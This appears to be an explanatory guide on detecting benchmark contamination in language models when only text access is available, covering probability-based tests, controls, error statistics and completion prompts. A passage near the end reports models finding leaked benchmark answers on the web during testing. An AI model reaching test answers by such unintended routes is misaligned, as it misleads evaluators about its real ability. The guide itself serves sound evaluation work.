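# Detecting benchmark contamination when a model can be reached only through text

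## What benchmark contamination is and what a text-only interface shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI models. Benchmark contamination occurs when those questions, their answers or close variants appear in a model's training data. Large language models learn from text gathered across the web, where popular benchmarks appear in public repositories, papers and forum threads. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, in which case its score overstates its ability.

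*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) gives the basic condition for contamination as D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅, meaning that the training set and the test set share at least one element. The overlap can arise in pre-training (the long first phase of training on general text), in later fine-tuning on narrower data, or after release, when users expose test items in their conversations with the model. Read literally, the formula covers only identical items, which is too narrow for an audit. The survey also counts masked, reworded and outdated copies of a benchmark as contamination.

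### Exposure, reproduction and inflation

Someone who calls a model contaminated may mean that its training data included the benchmark items (exposure), that it can write the items out (reproduction), or that its score is higher than it would have been without training on them (inflation). Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *LogProber*, separated exposure from inflation by experiment. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on reworded items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of trick problems from psychology. One copy learned to predict both questions and answers, a second only the questions, and a third only the answers, with the question supplied as input. They then measured accuracy and how predictable the wording of each question had become.

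Training on questions and answers together raised accuracy, and a test of familiarity with the questions clearly detected the training. The test also detected training on questions alone, but that training did not raise accuracy. Training on answers alone raised accuracy, but the test did not detect it at all. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a score is inflated just by testing whether the model has memorized the questions.

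A model can also reproduce text that was not in its training data. Yax and colleagues give the example of a model that has to continue the sequence 17817817817817817. Many models will supply an 8 with very high probability because the text is easy to predict, though that exact question was almost certainly not in any model's training data. Conversely, a model may be unable to recite any of a text that appeared once in its training data.

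### One item in five forms

What leaked matters as much as whether anything leaked. Here is an invented benchmark item: "A ferry carries 14 cars per crossing. How many crossings does it need for 100 cars?" The reference answer is 8. The training data might contain this item in any of these forms.

| Form | Text in the training data |
|---|---|
| Question alone | A ferry carries 14 cars per crossing. How many crossings does it need for 100 cars? |
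| Question with answer | A ferry carries 14 cars per crossing. How many crossings does it need for 100 cars? Answer: 8 |
| Answer alone | Arithmetic set B, item 41: 8 |
| Paraphrase | A boat has room for 14 vehicles. To move 100 vehicles, how many trips must it make? Answer: 8 |
| Translation | Eine Fähre befördert 14 Autos pro Überfahrt. Wie viele Überfahrten braucht sie für 100 Autos? Antwort: 8 |

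Cheng and colleagues call it "text contamination" when the training data includes a benchmark question without its answer, and "text-label contamination" when it includes both. An answer key without the questions is of little use to a model unless something else in the training data links each answer to its question.

Paraphrases and translations of test items are hard for an auditor to detect because they give away the answers without using the wording that most detection tests look for. Cheng and colleagues report earlier work in which training on translated test sets raised scores on the English originals and evaded existing detectors. Their survey also cites evidence that the effect almost vanishes when the test set is translated into a language with little training text.

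### How a model generates text, and what each kind of access reveals

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, and the serving software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The temperature setting affects which token is picked. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two candidates have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, these stay the same at temperature 1 but become about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding. Greedy output is useful in an audit because it shows the model's most likely token at each step, whereas a sample at temperature 1 is only one of many possible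 outputs.

With the weights, an auditor can run the model on any text, read every probability and internal activation, and fine-tune copies for comparison. With probability-level access, the auditor can see token probabilities but not the weights or activations. With text-only access, the auditor sees only the chosen tokens, so a token with probability 0.99 looks the same as one with probability 0.3.

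These levels are usually called white-box, gray-box and black-box, but authors use the terms inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues class methods that use token probabilities as gray-box. Yax and colleagues call their setting "black box" although their method reads the log-probability of every token in the question. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term for a method that reads log-probabilities. The label in a paper's title therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the method will run on a commercial API (the programming interface through which customers send requests to a model).

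### The tests that need probabilities

The oldest of these tests uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)), the exponential of the average surprise per token. If a model gives the five tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, its perplexity is about 2.15. If the model had trained on that text, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, for a perplexity of 1.39. But plain, formulaic prose has low perplexity whether or not the model has seen it. A common correction, the zlib ratio, divides the log of the perplexity by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program.

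*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. In the five-token example above, setting k to 20 selects one token, so the score is log 0.1 = −2.30 for the unseen text and log 0.5 = −0.69 for the seen one. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and training on the text raises most of those probabilities. On the paper's own test set, the method's AUC (defined below) was 7.4% higher than that of the strongest earlier baseline, and the method worked better on larger models and longer texts.

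Oren and colleagues ignore the wording of individual items and use the order of the whole benchmark. Public repositories list a benchmark's questions in one particular order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer it. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Cut the benchmark into consecutive blocks (50 in their main experiments).
2. Compute the log-probability of each block in its published order.
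3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times (51 in those experiments) and average the log-probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published-order value, and run a one-sided t-test for whether the differences have a mean above zero.

This test is attractive because its false-positive rate comes from the mathematics, with no threshold to tune. To check the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with benchmarks planted in it between 1 and 100 times. Every benchmark planted ten or more times gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹ or lower. The three planted once gave 0.16, 0.48 and 0.46, so the test did not detect them. A follow-up put the detection threshold at around four copies.

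The guarantee holds only if the order of the file is arbitrary. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, comes as 57 subject files, and for 14 of them the test flagged one of two models that could not have trained on them. Oren and colleagues suspected that those files were not in random order and left them out. Their method also detects only verbatim copies of the file, so it would miss the paraphrased and translated versions of the ferry example.

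CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) is the newest of the four. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) observe that a few examples from an unfamiliar dataset usually help a model predict the next one, whereas examples from a memorised dataset add little and can disrupt recall. For each item x, they compute the average log-probability of its tokens, first alone and then with other items from the same dataset placed before it. Δ(x) is the second value minus the first. The score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative, meaning that the added context made prediction worse.

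Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a red flag. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, though some reach 60%, and they advise comparing several models on the same dataset before drawing a conclusion. Fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU also produced high scores on MMLU questions held out of the fine-tuning. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of material, and Zawalski and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training corpus. This breadth is useful for the paraphrased ferry example, but it is a serious weakness when the claim is that a developer trained on these particular items.

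### What the commercial APIs return in late 2026

All four tests need the probability of a text that the auditor supplies. Whether an auditor can get that probability, or anything close to it, depends on the provider and the model version.

Anthropic no longer lets users control most of the relevant settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that prefills the reply (writes its opening words for the model) returns an error. Users should leave out the temperature setting, and the model always reasons before it answers. Users can ask for a summary of that reasoning, but Anthropic's *migration guide* for the earlier Claude Fable 5 states that the API never returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for the field that records why a reply ended, and its example reply has no field for log-probabilities.

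The evidence for OpenAI is more scattered, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra does not return log-probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained log-probabilities from those older models by setting reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists reasoning levels from low to max, with no option to switch reasoning off. The vendor EvoLink, a second-hand source, also lists temperature and log-probabilities as rejected on GPT-6 Astra.

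Google is more open on this point. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, it announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in the Gemini API on Vertex AI, its cloud service. Google Cloud's reference documentation also lists a stop reason, RECITATION, for replies that may repeat a source. Both documents describe the API in general, and a given Gemini model may support less.

The last column of the table comes from an audit of endpoints for two Chinese models in *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). A dash means that none of these sources settles the point, and sending a test request is the quickest way to find out.

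| Feature | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini on Vertex AI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-k2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of generated tokens | No field in the example reply | Rejected (EvoLink) | Yes, with top alternatives | — |
| Log-probabilities of prompt tokens | — | — | — | — |
| Prefill | Returns an error | — | — | Accepted |
| Temperature control | Omit; some values return an error | Rejected (EvoLink) | — | 0 on DeepSeek; 0.6 on Kimi |
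| Reasoning | Always on; summary on request | Low to max, no "none" | — | — |
| Stop reasons | Seven, including refusal and max_tokens | — | Include STOP, MAX_TOKENS, SAFETY, RECITATION | — |

Only the access in the second row would make the probability tests possible again, and no source here describes a commercial endpoint that offers it. Some providers are phasing out prefill. Lau and colleagues could still use it on Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's current top model no longer supports it.

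### Why log-probabilities of generated tokens are not enough

Google's log-probabilities mostly don't solve the problem. Perplexity, Min-K% Prob, the order test and CoDeC all need p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), where x is the benchmark's own text, but the API returns the probability of each token the model wrote, given what it had written before. If the auditor supplies the first sentence of the ferry item and the model continues "How long does the trip take?", the log-probabilities are for that sentence, not for the benchmark's real question.

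An auditor could try to get probabilities for the true text by sending it up to each position, requesting one more token, and looking for the real next token among the alternatives returned. But a chat model given half a sentence often replies to it instead of continuing it, a problem that prefill used to help with. Also, any token outside the short list of alternatives gets no probability, and Min-K% Prob averages exactly these unlikely tokens.

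The number of requests is a further obstacle. Scoring a benchmark of 1,000 questions at 60 tokens each once takes 60,000 requests, and the order test with 51 shuffles needs 52 such passes, or about 3.1 million requests.

Compulsory reasoning makes the problem worse because the first visible token then depends on hidden text as well as the prompt, so its probability is no longer the one the test needs. Even the one-token request can fail on Claude Fable 5.2, where reasoning counts towards the length limit. Anthropic warns that a reply with a small limit can end before any text appears. Some text-only methods estimate the missing quantities from repeated samples or next-word predictions, but these estimates have their own errors.

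### Measures for comparing texts and judging tests

Text-only tests mostly compare the model's output with the benchmark's text. For example, if the auditor provides the first sentence of the ferry item, the model might continue "How many crossings are needed for 100 cars?", while the benchmark's wording is "How many crossings does it need for 100 cars?"

Exact match counts a completion only if it reproduces the true text after trivial normalisation such as lower-casing. Here it is 0.

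ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is "How many crossings for 100 cars", which has six words. The true text has nine words and the generated text has eight, so recall is 6 / 9 = 0.67 and precision is 6 / 8 = 0.75. The usual combined score is 2 × 6 / (9 + 8) = 0.71.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Counted in words, the distance here is 3 (two substitutions and one deletion).

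A ROUGE-L of 0.71 may not be strong evidence of memorization here, because a question about a ferry and 100 cars has few plausible endings. Scores like these can be interpreted only by comparing them with scores on items the model cannot have seen.

Two rates describe how well a test separates seen items from unseen ones. Suppose a test gives four seen items the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four unseen items the scores 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the auditor flags everything above 0.5, she correctly flags three of the four seen items, a true-positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four unseen items, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 removes the false positive, but she then flags only two of the four seen items.

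AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Here the seen item scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A test can have a respectable AUC and still be useless in practice. The table compares the figures of Zawalski and colleagues with those of Lau and colleagues, who followed the same general protocol. Both groups tried to distinguish whole datasets that a model had seen in training from those it had not, using open models with known training data.

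| Test | AUC, Zawalski and colleagues | AUC, Lau and colleagues | True-positive rate at 5% false positives, Lau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) | 0.757 | 0.585 | 12.0% |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.785 | 0.599 | 13.4% |
| zlib ratio | 0.896 | 0.759 | 14.7% |
| CoDeC | 0.999 | 0.961 | 69.8% |

The zlib ratio has an AUC of 0.759, but at a 5% false positive rate it detects only about one in seven contaminated datasets. The two AUC columns also show that Loss and Min-K% Prob each dropped by more than 0.17 when the mix of models and datasets changed. A test's AUC therefore depends on the models and datasets it was run on, and may not carry over to a new benchmark or model.

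## Choosing the claim to test, the controls and the settings

An auditor has to measure a test's error rates again for her own model and benchmark. She does this with controls, which are texts or models for which she already knows the correct test result. The controls she needs depend on what she wants to claim.

### The claim decides the test

| Claim | Useful tests | What would count as evidence | What would not |
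|---|---|---|---|
| The model trained on this item | Completing the item; recalling details found nowhere else | A long, hard-to-guess passage, word for word | A correct answer |
| The model trained on this dataset | The same tests over many items | Clearly more flags on the benchmark than on matched controls | One flagged item |
| This score is inflated | Comparing scores on original, rewritten and new questions | A drop on equally hard new questions that other models do not show | Reciting the questions |

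Claims about single items are the hardest to support. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this difficulty under nearly ideal conditions. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty. The institute's released run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions, served as the control.

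Even with this twin and full log-probabilities, their main test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate. If 5% of the candidate documents had been in the training data, 83% of the flagged ones would have been false alarms. Evidence about the collection as a whole was much stronger. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on the collection. When Banaei and colleagues replaced the twin with the public checkpoint from before the final training stage, they needed 87 pairs.

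Repetition also makes detection easier. For scientific papers inserted one, two, four and eight times, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%, respectively. Items from a popular benchmark may well appear online many times, so it may still be possible to test claims about single items. But a text-only auditor has neither the twin nor the log-probabilities and should expect lower detection rates.

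An auditor making an item claim also has to specify whether near copies count. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag unseen neighbours of a training item, which gives an accused developer an easy way to challenge the auditor. The tests can also miss near copies. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) replaced a single token in training texts with a random one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, one of their tests flagged at most 0.3% of these altered texts. A flagged neighbour may be a correct finding if the auditor claims that the benchmark "or close variants" leaked, but it is a mistake if the claim is that this exact question leaked.

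### Negative and positive controls

The usual negative control is a set of questions that resemble the benchmark but date from after the model's training cutoff. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, as controls for a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 older competition problems. Only the 2026 problems were newer than all seven models. MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent contests, had also found similar versions of several 2025 questions that were online before the contest. An auditor should therefore search the web for earlier versions of each control question.

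Controls should be about as easy to guess as the benchmark items, so they should match them in topic, length, difficulty, format and stock phrases. Anand counted 6,519 copies of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in OLMo 2's training data. A model can supply that ending without having seen the problem, so controls without such endings would make the test look more reliable than it is. An auditor can also write her own controls, but these are safest on first use because questions sent to a provider may end up in a later model's training data.

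Another check is to compare the model with models from other families. If several developers' models all complete the ferry question in the benchmark's exact words, the ending is probably predictable. New questions cannot show how easy that particular ending is to guess. In Anand's experiment, the comparison removed most flags for six of the seven models. However, other developers may have trained on the same popular benchmark, and the comparison would then hide real contamination.

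Positive controls show whether the test can detect anything on the model in question. Lau and colleagues applied a test that worked well on open models to five commercial ones. On Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, 93% of the replies to prompts without added context were written as an assistant's answer instead of continuing the text, and the correct next token appeared at only about 1% of positions. On Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they expected to test positive scored close to the 2026 controls. MMLU, one of the most widely copied benchmarks, scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models. Without the expected positives, an auditor might have taken these results as evidence that the models were not contaminated.

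An older benchmark in the same format, with many public copies, is a fairer positive control than a famous speech. A speech that appears thousands of times in the training data is too easy, because a model may reproduce it while failing to reproduce a benchmark that appeared five times.

### Why dates make poor controls

Most evaluations of these tests treat text from before the model's training cutoff as "seen" and text from after it as "unseen". But old and new text also differ in other ways, and a test may be detecting those differences rather than whether the model saw the text.

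Duan and colleagues showed the effect on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They compared Wikipedia passages from the training set with unseen passages from the held-out test set, which came from the same period. The best of five tests reached an AUC of only 0.579 on the largest model. They then replaced the unseen passages with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles. The best AUC rose to 0.796, although the models and the seen passages were the same. Part of the reason is that the later articles share less wording with the training data. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also occurred somewhere in that data, compared with more than 30% for the original unseen passages.

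In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) went further and left the model out altogether. Their "blind" methods look only at the text, for example at the dates it mentions or the words it uses, and guess whether it belongs to the seen or the unseen group. On all eight published test sets that they tried, the blind methods beat the best reported results from tests that do query a model. Seven of the eight sets consist of text, and the table shows five of these:

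| Test set | Measure | Best test that queries a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events before 2017 or after 2022) | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (older books or books from 2023 on) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | True positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
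| arXiv papers, one month either side of the cutoff | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For WikiMIA, a test that checked only whether the latest date in a passage fell before 2023 found 52.3% of the seen passages at a 5% false positive rate. Even with the one-month gap in the last row, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer-vision conference.

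Newer test sets do not necessarily solve this. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), which presents a test based on generated text, also reports results on WikiMIA-24. According to its footnotes, this update only moves the date boundary and probably has the same flaw.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reached similar conclusions with a classifier that counts words. It separated the two halves of WikiMIA with an AUC of 0.99 and those of BookMIA with 0.94. The Gutenberg set's designers had already matched its books by year of publication, but the classifier picked up changes in the website's boilerplate. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, it still reached 0.89, partly because recent uploads had less old formatting and fewer racial slurs. Sampling arXiv papers from the month before and the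 month after the cutoff brought the AUC down to 0.534, close to guessing.

An auditor can run the same check on her own controls before spending anything on model queries:

1. Label each benchmark item and each control, and count the words in them. Meeus and colleagues kept only words that occurred in at least 5% of the documents.
2. Train a simple classifier on 80% of the texts to tell the groups apart. Theirs was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees.
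3. Measure the AUC on the remaining 20%, and repeat with several random splits.
4. If the AUC is well above 0.5, find the words responsible and replace the controls.

A good result here does not prove that the groups are alike, because a better classifier might still separate them. The estimate will also be noisy, because with 60 controls each held-out fifth contains only 12.

Dates probably matter less for mathematics benchmarks than for Wikipedia, since few mathematics questions mention current events, but subject matter can still distort the comparison. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, arXiv papers that the model had never seen also became easier for it to predict, because most of the inserted text came from other arXiv papers. Their log-probability rose by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 gained from training on a particular paper. An auditor who compared seen physics papers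 with unseen news stories would mostly measure how much physics was in the training data.

### Can controls ever give a false-positive rate?

Suppose the controls pass the word-count check and none of them raises a false alarm. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the auditor still does not know the false-positive rate she needs. That rate is the chance that the test would flag this benchmark if the developer had trained the model without it:

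FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is drawn from Train(D₀)

Here x is the benchmark, D₀ is the training data with x removed, and f is a model trained on D₀. T is the test score, and S is the range of scores the auditor flags. The probability is over repeated training runs, with the benchmark held fixed. Controls instead give the share of many different texts that are flagged, with the model held fixed.

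The false-positive rate estimated from the controls can differ greatly from the real rate. If half of all models trained without the benchmark would complete it anyway, by some accident of training, and no model would complete any of the controls, the estimate would be 0 but the real rate would be 50%. To estimate the real rate directly, the auditor would have to retrain the commercial model many times without the benchmark, on data she has never seen.

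Zhang and colleagues reject two common ways around the problem. One is to compare items from just before the cutoff with items from just after it. This may remove the difference in style, but it covers only the newest items, and the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, because developers sometimes add later data.

The other is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer removed every extract of the Harry Potter books from the training data. Suppose the author had picked the hero's name at random from options that included "Leo Osborne". The published version would still be more familiar to the model than the Osborne version, since the web is full of reviews, summaries and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Similarly, papers quote questions from well-known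 benchmarks and forum users discuss them, so a model can become familiar with an item without training on the benchmark file.

They accept three kinds of evidence. Two require preparation before publication: random markers, where the owner draws one string from many equally likely ones and so knows the false-positive rate in advance, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the choice of words. The third is available for benchmarks that already exist. If the model reproduces a long and unpredictable passage word for word, the chance of a false positive is roughly at most

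|P| / |U|

where |P| is the number of prompts tried and |U| is the number of plausible outputs, assuming that all of them are about equally likely. For the ferry question, an auditor might think of 20 natural ways to end the text. If she tries 10 prompts, the bound is 10/20, or 50%, and a match means little. For a 50-word passage with at least a million plausible versions, the bound for the same 10 prompts is 0.001%. In practice nobody can count the plausible outputs, so the formula mainly explains why long passages, unusual wording and few prompts make better evidence.

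This last route also has critics. Anand cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that models can complete text verbatim without having trained on it, and a proposal by Cooper and colleagues to compare extraction rates with those for matched unseen texts. That comparison again requires controls, which are difficult to match.

The experiment by Banaei and colleagues partly answers the main argument by showing that someone with an open training recipe can produce the missing comparison model. A run with the data in a different random order recovered 92% of the exact twin's advantage over guessing. But that run used the developer's exact data mixture, which outsiders do not have for a commercial model. For such models, the argument by Zhang and colleagues seems right, and Lau and colleagues concede that black-box evidence alone cannot prove the use of specific data. Controls can still show that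 a test is unreliable. They can also support a weaker claim, for example that the model completes benchmark items far more often than similar new ones. How strongly this points to training depends on how closely the new items match the benchmark items.

### How many controls are enough

A clean result on a small set of controls leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent controls all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

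p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 clean controls, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, so the auditor can say only that the rate is probably below 4.9%. For a limit under 1%, she needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 clean controls. With n clean controls, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Clean controls | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 30 (one year of AIME problems) | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
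| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single false alarm among 60 controls raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 7.7%, and an auditor who expects one false alarm needs 473 controls to keep the limit below 1%. Even with no false alarms, 299 controls are needed, and the AIME has only 30 problems a year, so collecting that many would take ten years of contests. Most auditors will have to combine several sources or write questions themselves, and both make it harder to match the benchmark's style.

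Pooling results across models helps less than it appears to, because trials on the same problem are not independent. If a problem has a guessable ending, several models may guess it. Anand gave seven models the first 40% or 60% of each control problem, saw no exact-match false alarms, and reports a 95% interval of 0 to 0.9%. The 420 trials used the same 60 problems, so the relevant sample size for a verdict on one model is 60.

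The calculation also has to count the same unit that the claim is about. If the controls are single items, it limits only the error rate for single items. An auditor who claims that her test wrongly accuses fewer than 5% of datasets needs 59 clean control datasets, and 60 questions from one contest count as only one or two datasets.

A tester with few control datasets can compare individual items instead of whole datasets. Suppose a test flags 30 of 500 benchmark items and none of 60 control items. If both kinds of item were equally likely to be flagged, the chance that all 30 flags would fall on the benchmark is about 3%, by Fisher's exact test (a standard comparison of two proportions). The result is significant at the usual 5% level, provided the controls are a fair match.

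### Correcting for many benchmarks or prompts

That 3% is weaker evidence if the auditor tested ten benchmarks and this was one of the better results. If all ten benchmarks are clean and the tests are independent, each with a 5% chance of a false accusation, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten benchmarks, the threshold becomes 0.5%, and the benchmark in the example would need 45 flags instead of 30 to meet it. This keeps the chance of any false accusation below 5% but misses more real cases.

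A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are false. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a measure of this kind for audits of many items, because an average false-positive rate does not limit the share of errors among the items the auditor flags. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m. She then flags every benchmark up to that rank.

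Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1. Without a correction, the auditor would flag five benchmarks. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so she flags four. With Bonferroni, she flags two. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out that p-values from this kind of test depend on one another, which makes the false discovery rate harder to guarantee. Sharing one set of controls creates such dependence, because an unusually clean set makes every benchmark look more contaminated. Bonferroni remains valid when the p-values are dependent.

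When documents are tested individually, correcting for multiple comparisons can leave no positive findings. After Banaei and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, their main test identified no training documents, even in pools where half the documents came from the training data.

Trying several prompts creates the same problem. An auditor who writes five prompts and reports only the most successful one has still run five tests. The simplest remedy is to run all five on the controls too, and to count a control as a false alarm if any of the five succeeds. Writing down the hypotheses and thresholds in advance also helps. Anand fixed four hypotheses before his main experiment and reported the one that failed along with the three that held.

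### Settings to fix and record

The auditor should use the same settings for the benchmark, the controls and any repeat of the audit, and publish them with the results:

- Model version: the full dated name where the provider offers one, and the dates of the requests. A general name may point to a newer model next month. The record should also give the stated training cutoff, or note that there is none. Lau and colleagues found no public cutoff for Kimi-k2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so even their 2026 controls may have been in the training data.
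- System prompt: the exact text of these standing instructions, or a note that there were none. Consumer chat apps add their own, so the API is the better choice.
- Temperature: 0 where the provider allows it. Otherwise the auditor should send each request several times and report how many.
- Reasoning effort: the lowest level on offer, since a model that reasons at length may work out an ending that it does not remember.
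- Tools: web search, file access and code execution all off.

Web search can do the most damage, because it lets the model find the answers during the test. Anthropic met this problem on BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions require long web searches. In March 2026 it corrected several of its published scores after an improved detection system found that its models had reached some answers in unintended ways. For Claude Opus 4.6 working as a team of agents, Anthropic flagged 11 such cases, blocked more pages and ran the questions again. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes the same check on that model, which answered 5 of its 11 flagged questions correctly when they were rerun. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

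The models could open web pages containing these answers while taking the test, so the answers did not have to be in the training data. Blocking the pages removed the problem without any change to the models, but it would not remove training exposure, which stays in the weights. The reruns also suggest that finding a leaked answer does not always inflate a score, since the models could solve about half or more of the flagged questions without the leak.

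Web search can produce a convincing false positive in a contamination audit, because a model may complete a benchmark question perfectly by finding the file online during the test. If the model also completes public questions written after its training cutoff, but not the auditor's unpublished ones, search is a likely explanation.

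## Asking the model to complete or recognise benchmark text

The most direct text-only test is to give the model the opening of a benchmark question and check whether it can write the rest. In other tests, the model has to fill in a missing answer option or pick the original wording from a set of paraphrases. These tests can support a claim that the model has seen the benchmark text or can reproduce it, but not that its score is inflated.

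### The completion test, step by step

1. Cut each item after a fixed share of its words, usually 40%, 60% or 80%.
2. Send only the first part, called the prefix. A base model (one without training as a chat assistant) simply continues the text. A chat model needs an instruction to continue it word for word.
3. Decode greedily, or at the lowest temperature the provider allows, with room for at least as many words as are missing.
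4. Compare the reply with the true remainder. For an exact match, the reply must begin with the whole remainder, after normalisation. For ROUGE-L, trim the reply to the remainder's length first, so that extra text does not lower the score.
5. Repeat with the controls and compare the rates.

The result depends heavily on where the cut falls. Here is a longer version of the invented ferry question, with 45 words:

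> A ferry carries 14 cars per crossing. On Saturday morning 100 cars are waiting at the pier, but 9 drivers give up and turn back. The crew then closes 3 spaces for repairs. How many crossings does the ferry now need for the remaining cars?

The table shows what a model that had never seen this question might write after an 80% prefix and after a 40% prefix.

| Prefix | Words left | True remainder | Possible reply | ROUGE-L |
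|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | does the ferry now need for the remaining cars? | does the ferry need for the remaining cars? | 0.94 |
| 40% | 27 | 9 drivers give up and turn back. The crew then closes 3 spaces for repairs. How many crossings does the ferry now need for the remaining cars? | the ferry can only make 5 crossings before dark. How many cars will be left at the pier when it stops for the night? | 0.24 |

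Auditors often flag an item when ROUGE-L reaches 0.75, so they would wrongly flag the reply to the 80% prefix, which differs from an exact match only by the word "now". The 40% prefix gives no hint of the drivers who turn back or the closed spaces, so a model that wrote all 27 words would almost certainly have seen the question before. But exact match is easy to fail. A model that remembered the whole passage but wrote "two spaces" instead of "3 spaces" would fail it despite a ROUGE-L of 0.96.

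### Naming the dataset in the prompt

*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) introduced the version of the test for chat models. Its "guided instruction" names the dataset and the split (the portion meant for training, validation or testing). It gives the opening of an item, with its label if there is one, and tells the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. A second prompt, the "general instruction", asks for a suitable ending without naming the source.

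One of their examples comes from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The first text describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and ends "It waited at the top." With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which is the second sentence of the pair in the dataset. With the general instruction, it wrote a longer sentence with the same meaning.

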